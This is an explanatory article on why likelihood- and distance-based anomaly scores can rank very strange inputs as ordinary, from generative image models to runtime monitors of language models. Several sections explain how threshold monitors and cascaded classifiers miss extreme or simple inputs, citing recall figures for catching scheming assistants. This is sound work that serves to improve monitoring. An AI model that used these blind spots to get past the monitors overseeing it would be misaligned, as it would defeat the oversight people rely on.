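# Why anomaly scores can fall as inputs become stranger, and what this means for monitors of language models

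## What is an anomaly score, and what does it mean for it to fall?

Anomaly detection means picking out inputs that differ from the data a system was built on. A detector compares each new input with that reference data and gives it an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the data. Most detectors behave this way for most inputs. With some, however, the score rises as inputs become mildly unusual but falls again for very unusual ones, a failure that is easy to overlook. The best-known cases come from generative models of images, which assigned some images unlike their training data a higher probability than images similar to it. The problem now matters for language models too, because researchers have begun to propose using anomaly scores to monitor them.

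A monitor scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal states while the model runs, and flags some of them for blocking or review. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply monitors to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They use the usual definitions, in which an input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. OOD inputs are not necessarily dangerous, or even difficult. A network can get some of them right and some in-distribution inputs wrong, so an anomaly score is only a rough guide to error. For language models, the reference data is usually much narrower than the pretraining data, and might be a collection of safe conversations.

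### From a score to a decision

Nearly all detectors end by comparing a score with a threshold. In the notation of *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025), they flag the input x if its score o(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise let it through. The developer has to choose the threshold τ by looking at ordinary traffic, since nobody has a sample of everything strange that might arrive.

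Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, chose the threshold so that 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations with an AI assistant scored above it. Their test set held 2,160 of these conversations, so the monitor wrongly flagged about 22 of them. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary safe inputs that the monitor flags, here 22/2,160 ≈ 1%. Recall is the share it flags, at the same threshold, of the inputs it is meant to catch. A monitor that flags 373 of 1,006 conversations in which the assistant schemes has a recall of 373/1,006 ≈ 37%, which is roughly what Feng and colleagues measured for a guard model (a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations) working alone.

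Both figures change when the threshold moves. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting one half. Suppose two ordinary inputs score 1 and 4, and two strange ones score 3 and 5. The strange input scores higher in three of the four pairs of one ordinary and one strange input, so AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) calls a ranking reversed when its AUROC is below 0.5.

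### Where the number comes from

Many anomaly scores are based on likelihood, the probability (or, for continuous data, the probability density) that a trained model assigns to an input. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. The likelihood of the text is the product of these probabilities, so a text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a likelihood of 1/64.

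Products like this shrink with every added token, so practitioners use averages instead. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. For the same three tokens, the average is (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8)/3 = ln 4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Image researchers use a similar average called bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the input's likelihood divided by the number of values in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if a model assigns it a probability of 2 to the power −9,216, it has 9,216/3,072 = 3 bits per dimension. A high value of either measure means the input is improbable under the model, so either can serve directly as an anomaly score.

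Other anomaly scores don't use the likelihood of the input. Distance scores measure how far a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, are from its activations on reference data. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the reference mean with each direction scaled by how much the reference data vary along it. Two units count as 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, and as 4 along one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Confidence scores use a classifier's output and assume that its top class will get a lower probability when the input is unfamiliar. If the top class gets a probability of 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Reconstruction scores use a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, and the score is the size of the difference between the original and the copy.

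None of these is a measurement of strangeness. Each is a quantity that somebody expects to go up when strangeness does.

### Stranger in what respect?

Testing whether a score falls as inputs become stranger requires a measure of strangeness that doesn't depend on the score. If "strange" just meant "high-scoring", no score could ever fall as inputs became stranger. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty is monotonic in an appropriate distance between the input and the training examples. The appropriate distance depends on the data, and for sentences the paper suggests similarity of meaning rather than a count of edited tokens. The choice makes a large difference. "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank refused the loan" differ by one word but have opposite meanings,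 while "Yes, the lender will give us the money" shares almost no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same thing.

An input can differ from the reference in its meaning, style, complexity, length or the magnitude of its values, and it can differ in one of these without differing in the others. A plain grey square would be unusual among street photographs, yet it is simpler than any of them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model built on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a given image does not.

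In text, the choice of axis can determine which detector looks better. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares scores based on a language model's density with scores based on a classifier's confidence, using 14 pairs of English datasets. The density scores were consistently better at detecting shifts in the background of the text, but worse at detecting shifts in its meaning.

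An anomaly score can seem to detect unusual texts when it is only responding to their length. One score that Saghir tested on spam messages reached an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530, almost chance, when Saghir compared spam only with normal messages of similar length. Matching by length also discards some texts, so the two figures describe somewhat different samples. Still, a result so close to chance leaves little evidence that the score detected anything about spam other than its length.

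Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged 98.4% once a Mahalanobis distance was added. The distance responded strongly to the change in language, as one might hope of an anomaly score, even though the change had nothing to do with harm. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that rate to 7.6%.

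Jaziri and colleagues, extending an earlier proof, show that under mild conditions, for any single score, some distributions other than the reference produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A monitor using that score would flag inputs from those distributions at the same rate as ordinary traffic, 1% in the example above. This inability to tell distributions apart is a different problem from a score that falls as inputs become stranger.

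### Reversal, rise and fall, and levelling off

Papers on detection failures often don't distinguish between a reversed ranking of two groups, a score that rises and then falls along a graded series, and a score that stops rising. These patterns have different consequences and require different evidence to establish.

A reversed ranking compares two groups of inputs and doesn't show how scores change between them. On a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets, Saghir measured the distance of each text's internal features from an ordinary reference and got an AUROC of 0.444, so the hateful texts tended to score as less anomalous. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain information about which texts were hateful.

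Showing a reversal requires data from both groups, a confidence interval for AUROC that stays below 0.5, and a score direction that the analyst fixed before looking at the labels. If the direction isn't fixed, flipping the sign of the score can hide the reversal by turning an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556. Saghir's cleanest case meets all three conditions. It tested online comments under a protocol fixed in advance and found an AUROC of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. But because the test compares only two groups, toxic and polite comments, it can't show whether the score falls as comments grow more toxic.

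A non-monotone score rises over part of a graded series and falls over another part. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) analyses a case simple enough to work out by hand. It starts with a network made of splines, which are curves that join at selected training points called knots. An existing method bounds the network's error by treating each coordinate of the input separately and adding the results. In one coordinate, the main part of the bound is zero at a knot and grows towards the middle between two knots.

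Suppose there are two training points, (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first coordinate then has knots at −1 and 1, and the second has knots at 0 and 2. The point (1, 0) sits on a knot in both coordinates, so its bound is zero, although the nearest training point is 2 units away. Along the straight line from the training point (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the second coordinate contributes nothing to the bound. If the splines are made of straight-line pieces, the first contributes an amount proportional to 1 − x², where x is the first coordinate. The middle column of the table gives the values along this line. The right-hand column shows a score that levels off instead, using the formula 1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which Ataei and colleagues offer as one part of a fix. Here d is the distance to the data, and ℓ is a length scale, set to 0.5.

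| Distance from nearest training point | Score that rises and falls | Score that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

To show that a score rises and then falls, a study has to record it at several steps along a named axis, as in the middle column. An overall average is not enough. For example, Ataei and colleagues sampled test points and counted how often the uncertainty rose in the direction away from the nearest knot. It already did so at roughly 85% of points with the uncorrected method, and at 98–99% with their correction.

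Graded series on real data are fairly uncommon. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) made one from intensive-care records by multiplying a single randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Few people would dispute that larger factors make stranger inputs. For most of the classifier-based uncertainty scores they tested, AUROC fell as the factor increased and ended far below chance. This is a decline along the series, which does not require an earlier rise.

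Many anomaly scores do rise as inputs become stranger. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), every method compared got better at detecting corrupted images with each increase in severity across five levels. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports a score that was lowest on training data, slightly higher on new in-distribution text, higher again on nearby OOD text and highest on distant OOD text. Falling is a fault of particular scores on particular axes, so it has to be shown in each case.

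Levelling off is the mildest of these faults and the easiest to misread. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tracks detectors on increasingly corrupted photographs. As severity rose, the Mahalanobis detector improved less than its rivals, and at the two highest levels it performed worse than a plain classifier baseline. This looks like a fall on a chart of rankings, but the detector's own performance was still improving. AUROC can also hide a rise in scores because it cannot exceed 1. Once a detector separates two groups perfectly, the AUROC curve goes flat even if the scores keep rising. Only the raw scores, tracked as inputs become much stranger, can show whether the score itself has stopped rising.

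Pooling all OOD test inputs into a single AUROC can hide a fall in scores. Suppose that 80 of 100 OOD inputs are mildly strange and score above all ordinary traffic, while the other 20 are extremely strange and score below all of it. The AUROC is a respectable 0.80 overall, but 0 for the 20 extreme inputs alone.

### What a one-sided threshold lets through

Suppose a monitor applies a threshold of 0.8 to the scores in the table above. With the score that levels off, the monitor flags every input from distance 1 outward, so the plateau does no harm. (If the threshold were above the plateau, the monitor would flag nothing.) With the score that rises and falls, the monitor flags the input at distance 1 but passes the one at distance 2. Only a high score triggers a review, so the monitor treats any input with a low score as normal, whatever produced that score.

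Careful calibration on ordinary data does not help with this. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains that ranking each new score against scores from held-out ordinary inputs gives a proper statistical test with a bound on the rate of false alarms. But the bound applies only to ordinary inputs, so a monitor can meet a 1% limit on false alarms while passing every extreme input it receives.

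The developer also can't fix this just by lowering the threshold. If very strange inputs score around the median of ordinary traffic, a threshold that catches half of them will also flag about half of ordinary traffic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for models that combine images and text, showing that no threshold that keeps the in-distribution data can reliably reject certain OOD environments.

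The fault is hard to notice in service because a false alarm reaches a reviewer or annoys a user, and somebody complains, while a miss looks like normal operation. Deployed systems widen this difference because reviewing everything fully would take too many resources. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight probe of the model's activations screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go on to a stronger classifier. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, which it never receives. The probe is a trained detector of harmful content, not an anomaly score, but an anomaly score used as the first stage would have the same limitation.

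Developers know this is a weak point. According to IT Brief UK, human reviewers at OpenAI see only interactions that appear problematic, and the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended real traffic. As one check, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this is weak reassurance if employees notice only the obvious cases.

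## Which strange images did generative models rate as ordinary?

In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested ignoring a neural network's answer when its input is unfamiliar. To detect such inputs, a second model estimates the probability density of the training inputs, and any input where that density is low counts as unfamiliar. The anomaly score is the input's negative log-likelihood under the second model. For photographs this was impractical for years, because nobody could build a good enough density model. By 2018 several kinds existed, and many researchers assumed they would give unfamiliar images a low likelihood.

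Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that it often fails. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow, which converts the numbers that make up an image into another list of the same length through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, researchers can compute the image's likelihood exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including dogs, horses and trucks. Then they measured bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs held out of training and on SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers from Google Street View.

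The held-out photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Lower means more likely, so Glow rated the house numbers as more ordinary than the kind of picture it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density about 2^3,300 times higher. A second pair of datasets gave the same result. After training on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, Glow averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothing and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

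Histograms showed that the whole distribution of house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihood, so these averages were not produced by a few freak images. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same shift with two other kinds of model, so the choice of Glow didn't explain it either. One was PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. The other was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a short hidden code. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. Stopping the training early would not have helped, since the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

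Models trained on other datasets had the same problem. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, gave CIFAR-10 images a modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet test images, and gave house numbers a far higher one.

However, the failure depends on which dataset the model is trained on. Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should, and Glow trained on digits gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Anyone who had tested only these pairings would have concluded that Bishop's score works well.

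Glow rated house numbers as somewhat less likely when it hadn't been trained on them. They averaged 2.057 bits per dimension under the model trained on SVHN and 2.389 under the one trained on CIFAR-10. That difference of about a third of a bit is small next to the gap of more than one bit between house numbers and photographs under the CIFAR-10 model.

The most extreme results came from artificial images. Under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform mid-grey square needed 0.589 bits per dimension, while random static needed 15.773. A model that treated all 256 possible pixel values as equally likely would need 8. Neither image resembles the photographs in CIFAR-10, but a score meant to measure strangeness rated the grey square as very ordinary and the static as very strange.

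### From static to plain colour

House numbers and photographs differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affected the likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* by comparing many datasets and building an artificial series of images.

The comparison used twelve datasets, converted to colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and scored by models trained on CIFAR-10. The models assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour. Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST and FashionMNIST came next, all greyscale collections with large empty backgrounds. SVHN followed, still ahead of CIFAR-10 itself. CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), two collections of faces, TinyImageNet and German traffic signs ranked below CIFAR-10, and random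 noise came last by a wide margin. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the average log-likelihood was −0.25 for constant images, −1.19 for SVHN, −2.21 for held-out CIFAR-10 images, −2.51 for traffic signs and −8.22 for noise.

CIFAR-10 therefore sat in the middle of the ranking, with strange images on both sides. The amount of detail in the images changed from one end of the ranking to the other.

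The artificial series varied this detail directly. The researchers average-pooled random static, replacing each block of pixels with the block's average colour, using blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. A block width of 1 leaves the static unchanged, a width of 4 produces a patchwork of 64 coloured squares, and a width of 32 leaves one colour for the entire image. Likelihood rose with each increase in block size.

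Only the pooling factor changes in this experiment, but pooling makes the pattern both coarser and fainter, because averages of many random values cluster around mid-grey. At a factor of 16, each square averages 256 random values, and the contrast between squares is about a sixteenth of what it was between pixels. Both changes may have contributed to the rise in likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that fading CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, by moving their pixels towards mid-grey, was enough to raise their likelihood.

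### How to read an AUROC near zero

Serrà and colleagues also computed AUROC for the raw score, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. These are some of their results for Glow.

| OOD images | AUROC of negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 |
| MNIST | 0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 |
| Random noise | 1.000 |

Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.001 means that the score separates digits from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. A randomly chosen photograph gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen digit 999 times in 1,000.

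Reversing the sign of the score helps only if the developer already knows that the strange inputs will be simple ones. It would raise the result for MNIST to 0.999, but it would lower the result for noise from 1.000 to 0 and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.391.

An AUROC near zero limits the recall of a monitor with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold flags 1% of ordinary images. Any strange image above it also scores higher than the other 99% of ordinary images, so recall multiplied by 0.99 can't exceed the AUROC. Recall is therefore at most about 0.1% for MNIST, 2.4% for constant images and 8.4% for house numbers. The same monitor would catch practically all of the random noise.

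The middle rows of the table show weaker detection than they seem to. Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the images Glow was trained on, and even new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.564, barely below the 0.582 for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also shares some kinds of animal and vehicle with CIFAR-10, so one could argue that a detector shouldn't flag much of it. That argument doesn't apply to traffic signs, for which 0.609 is a poor result.

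In these experiments, simpler images got lower anomaly scores, so one kind of extreme input (plain colours, digits on black) was rated as ordinary and another (static) was flagged. The experiments don't show that the score first rises and then falls as images become stranger. When an ordinary photograph fades to grey, the score falls from the start. The pooling series doesn't begin with ordinary images, since static and plain colour are both foreign to CIFAR-10, and it is hard to say which is stranger. The twelve datasets have no agreed order of strangeness either.

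### Do newer image models do the same?

Glow, PixelCNN and the VAEs of 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. Newer image generators often use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from an image step by step, or flow matching, in which it learns a smooth path from noise to image. Both produce much better pictures, so they might also be better at detecting images that aren't photographs.

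The reversal also appears in diffusion and flow-matching models. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports it for a diffusion model, using the likelihood from a single denoising step. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, scored images with a diffusion model's training objective, which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used flow matching, for which the likelihood itself is available. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, these last two papers report AUROCs of 0.091 and 0.105, hardly better than Glow's 0.083. The reversal again depended on which dataset the model was trained on.

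| Training data → OOD images | Diffusion (Heng and colleagues) | Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.091 | 0.105 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.179 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.574 | 0.496 |

Comparisons like the one in the last row need careful image preparation because the datasets have different resolutions, and enlarging a small image blurs it while shrinking a large one doesn't. Heng and colleagues' own detector, which uses a different score, reached 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA when they resized the images carelessly, because it was picking up the blur. It reached only 0.502 when they treated both datasets the same way.

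Corrupted photographs avoid this difficulty because the original and the altered version come from the same source. Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on 19 types of corruption. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for Gaussian noise and three other kinds of speckled noise, but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast. The AUROC averaged 0.59 over all 19 types but was below 0.5 for eight of them. The researchers pooled all levels of severity within each type, so the figures don't show whether heavier blur lowers the AUROC further.

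For faces, another experiment answers that question. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) took a diffusion model trained on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels and measured the likelihood of test portraits at seven levels of blur, from none to so much that only broad patches of colour could remain. Unlike the two-group comparisons, this series starts with ordinary images and makes them stranger by degrees, since few people would deny that a heavily blurred portrait is stranger than a sharp one. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more, so the anomaly score fell at each step.

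The same researchers asked which images a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood. They built a sampler that steers towards regions of high density. Depending on its settings, it produced blank images, blurry images or something like cartoon drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. In a test on CIFAR-10, each of 512 ordinary samples from the model was less likely than the corresponding steered sample. They also found a 97% correlation between a portrait's likelihood and how little information it contained, measured by its PNG file size. This correlation is partly a result of the design, because the portraits included blurred ones, and blurring shrinks a PNG file while raising the likelihood.

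### The ranking inside a single dataset

If simpler images get higher likelihoods, this should also hold among ordinary images. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several models. Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT (a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence) all gave the highest densities to smooth images with plain backgrounds and the lowest to busy, textured ones. The order was similar for I-JEPA, a network that learns features but doesn't generate images. The researchers had to construct its density estimate from those features.

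The rankings from quite different models agreed strongly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++. The size of each image as a JPEG file, a simple measure of compressibility, had correlations of 0.58 to 0.90 with the models' rankings.

A plentiful supply of simple training images can't be the main reason these models give simple images high density. Lu and colleagues retrained three models on only the tenth of CIFAR-10 that had received the lowest density, which contained the most complex images. The new rankings were still close to the old ones, with correlations of at least 0.80 for iGPT, 0.91 for PixelCNN++ and 1.00 for Glow. They then trained each model on a single complex image. Glow and iGPT still ranked the test set in nearly the same order as before (correlations of 0.84 or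 higher). PixelCNN++ did not (0.13), and seemed instead to give higher density to images that looked like its one training example. The main reason simple images receive high density is more disputed.

DINOv2, another feature-learning network, was the one clear exception. It showed almost no agreement with the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ or iGPT on CIFAR-10, but it did agree with the other models on larger ImageNet photographs. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the tiny CIFAR-10 images to fit DINOv2 distorted the CIFAR-10 result.

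A little noise can also remove the house numbers' advantage in likelihood. Lu and colleagues added so little random noise to SVHN that the variance of its pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, yet Glow then assigned the house numbers lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The pictures still showed house numbers and were no more like photographs of dogs and trucks than before. A detector that misses nearly all clean house numbers might therefore catch many of those taken with a slightly noisy camera.

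All of these likelihoods except the one for feature-learning networks are computed on pixels, and that choice strongly affects the results. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a diffusion model on the features that a CIFAR-10 classifier computes from each image. Its likelihoods separated the two datasets far better, and CIFAR-10 images now had the higher likelihood.

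Computing likelihood on features does not always prevent a reversed ranking, though. With ImageNet as the training data and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, as the OOD images, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.993 on features from DINOv2. On features from MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, the AUROC was 0.414, so the ranking was reversed again. A plain nearest-neighbour distance on the MAE features reached only 0.480, so the problem here was probably more with the features than with the likelihood.

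## Why can a density model prefer inputs it has never seen?

The images of house numbers gained density during training, even though they were unlike the training images. This is surprising because training raises the density on the training images, and the density over all possible images must total one, so a gain in one place requires a loss elsewhere. Researchers disagree about why it happened. Some of their explanations would hold even for a model that matched the training distribution perfectly, while others depend on the particular networks that people train.

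### Entropy and misfit

The average anomaly score of a group of inputs is the sum of two quantities, only one of which has anything to do with strangeness. Let q be the distribution that the inputs come from, and p the trained model. For a single input x,

−log p(x) = −log q(x) + log [q(x) / p(x)].

Averaging both sides over inputs drawn from q gives

average of −log p(x) = H(q) + D(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the inputs are and doesn't depend on the model. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which we can call the misfit. It is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the inputs are under their own distribution than under the model. The misfit is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, so it is roughly what an anomaly detector should measure. The average negative log-likelihood is the sum of the entropy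 and the misfit, so a group of inputs with low entropy can get a low score despite a large misfit.

A biased coin shows that the effect can occur without any training error. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the model assigns heads exactly that probability. A run of 100 ordinary flips scores 47 bits on average. If a broken recorder reports heads every time, a run of the same length scores 15 bits. The recorder's output has zero entropy, so all 15 bits are misfit, but the total is still far below 47.

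The identity is a textbook result, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) used in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* to explain the failures on images. They argue that photographs of animals and vehicles have much higher entropy than photographs of house numbers, and that images of clothing have higher entropy than images of digits. Even a perfect model of the higher-entropy images in each pair could therefore assign higher likelihood to the lower-entropy ones.

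The figures Nalisnick and colleagues published give a lower limit on the misfit. Their Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers, which is the entropy of the house numbers plus the misfit. The entropy is unknown, but a Glow trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 on them, and misfit can't be negative, so the entropy is at most 2.057. The misfit of the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits for an image of 3,072 values.

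This misfit means that a typical house number is at least 2^1,020 times denser under its own distribution than under the CIFAR-10 model. House numbers still scored as ordinary because CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension. For house numbers to reach that average, the misfit would have had to be at least 1.407 bits per dimension, or about 4,320 bits per image. The same subtraction for digits under the model trained on clothing gives a misfit of at least 1.833 − 1.262 = 0.571 bits per dimension, or about 450 bits per 784-pixel image.

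The identity also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. When a model trained on house numbers is given photographs, the photographs have higher entropy than the house numbers and the model fits them worse, so both terms raise their score and the detector works.

Even if strange inputs have a higher log-likelihood than ordinary ones on average, this may not hold for most pairs of inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound the AUROC using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Suppose the average gap is μ, and the difference between a random strange input and a random ordinary one has standard deviation σ. Then AUROC is at most σ²/μ². If the average gap is five standard deviations, AUROC can't exceed 0.04. Whether real datasets have gaps that wide is an empirical question. The paper doesn't measure how much entropy and misfit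 each contribute to the gap, because entropy is very hard to estimate for images.

### Same mean, smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had already offered their own explanation, based on the shape of the density. A flow's log-likelihood for an image is the sum of two terms. One is the log density, under a simple Gaussian, of the image's code, which is the list of numbers the flow turns the image into. The other, the volume term, measures how much the flow stretches space around the image. In an ordinary Glow, house numbers had slightly lower code densities than photographs but clearly higher volume terms, so the volume term seemed to explain their higher likelihood. The researchers then built a Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and it still rated house numbers as more likely than photographs.

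This constant-volume Glow is simple enough to analyse. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated its log density by a quadratic around the average image, and assumed that house numbers and photographs have the same average image, which is roughly true. For inputs with a single value, the difference in average log-likelihood between strange and ordinary inputs is then about

½ × curvature × (variance of strange inputs − variance of ordinary inputs).

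The log density curves downwards near a peak. Strange inputs with a smaller variance than the training data therefore have a higher likelihood, because they stay closer to the peak.

For the full constant-volume model, the sum over all pixel positions reduces to one term for each colour channel:

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2s².

Each of the three numbers is the amount by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in one channel. The a's depend on the network's weights, and s² is the variance of the Gaussian on the codes. Since the a's appear only as squares, no setting of the weights can make the expression negative. This fits the observation that neither averaging five models nor stopping the training early made a difference. It also fits the finding that fading images towards grey, which shrinks their variance, raises their likelihood.

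Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) points out that it amounts to replacing the model with a single Gaussian. A dataset of trousers, shoes and bags has several separate clusters, and a single Gaussian ignores the gaps between them. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) objects that the analysis treats the code density and the volume term as similar across all datasets, when in practice they differ considerably from one dataset to another.

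### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

The quadratic is exact for a Gaussian, which also shows how the most likely input can be one that never turns up. Suppose a model perfectly matches the distribution of vectors of 1,000 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a vector is half its squared length. The squared length of a random sample averages 1,000, so ordinary samples score about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A threshold of about 553 flags 1% of them.

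| Length relative to an ordinary sample | Score | Above the 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 125 | No |
| 0.9 | 405 | No |
| 1 | 500 | No |
| 1.1 | 605 | Yes |

The monitor flags a vector only 10% longer than typical, because its score is nearly five standard deviations above the average, but passes a vector of zeros, whose score is more than 22 standard deviations below the average.

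The density at the origin is e^500 times the density at an ordinary sample, yet the chance that a sample has less than half the ordinary length is below 1 in 10^138. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with high density can still have a tiny probability if its volume is small enough. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2^1,000, which leaves very little volume near the origin. Nearly all samples fall in a thin shell farther out, where the density is much lower but the volume is vastly greater.

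The Gaussian also connects the curvature argument to entropy. Suppose a second source produces vectors with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 in each coordinate. These vectors score 405 on average, 95 less than ordinary samples, because their lower entropy reduces the score by 105 (in natural-log units) and their misfit adds 10. The AUROC is about 0.0005, so the ranking is almost completely reversed even though the model has no error.

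In all five types of flow that Osada and colleagues tested, making images simpler moved their codes towards the region of highest density, which for a Gaussian code is the origin. In an ordinary Glow, however, the codes of house numbers are not near the origin. Their lengths are close to 55.4, the square root of 3,072, as are those of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the house numbers' advantage comes through the volume term.

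### Densities depend on the coordinates

The volume term accounts for how densities change when the same inputs are described with different numbers. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) object to density scores because of this change. They hold that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's result for an input should not depend on which reversible encoding is used. A photograph of a dog is just as ordinary or strange whether it is stored as a grid of pixel values or as a losslessly compressed file. Density scores violate this principle because they depend on the encoding.

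If z = f(x) is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates for a single number, the density of z equals the density of x divided by the slope of f. The density drops where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. The table shows two inputs under two changes of coordinates.

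| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| z = x² | 1 | 1 |
| z = x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

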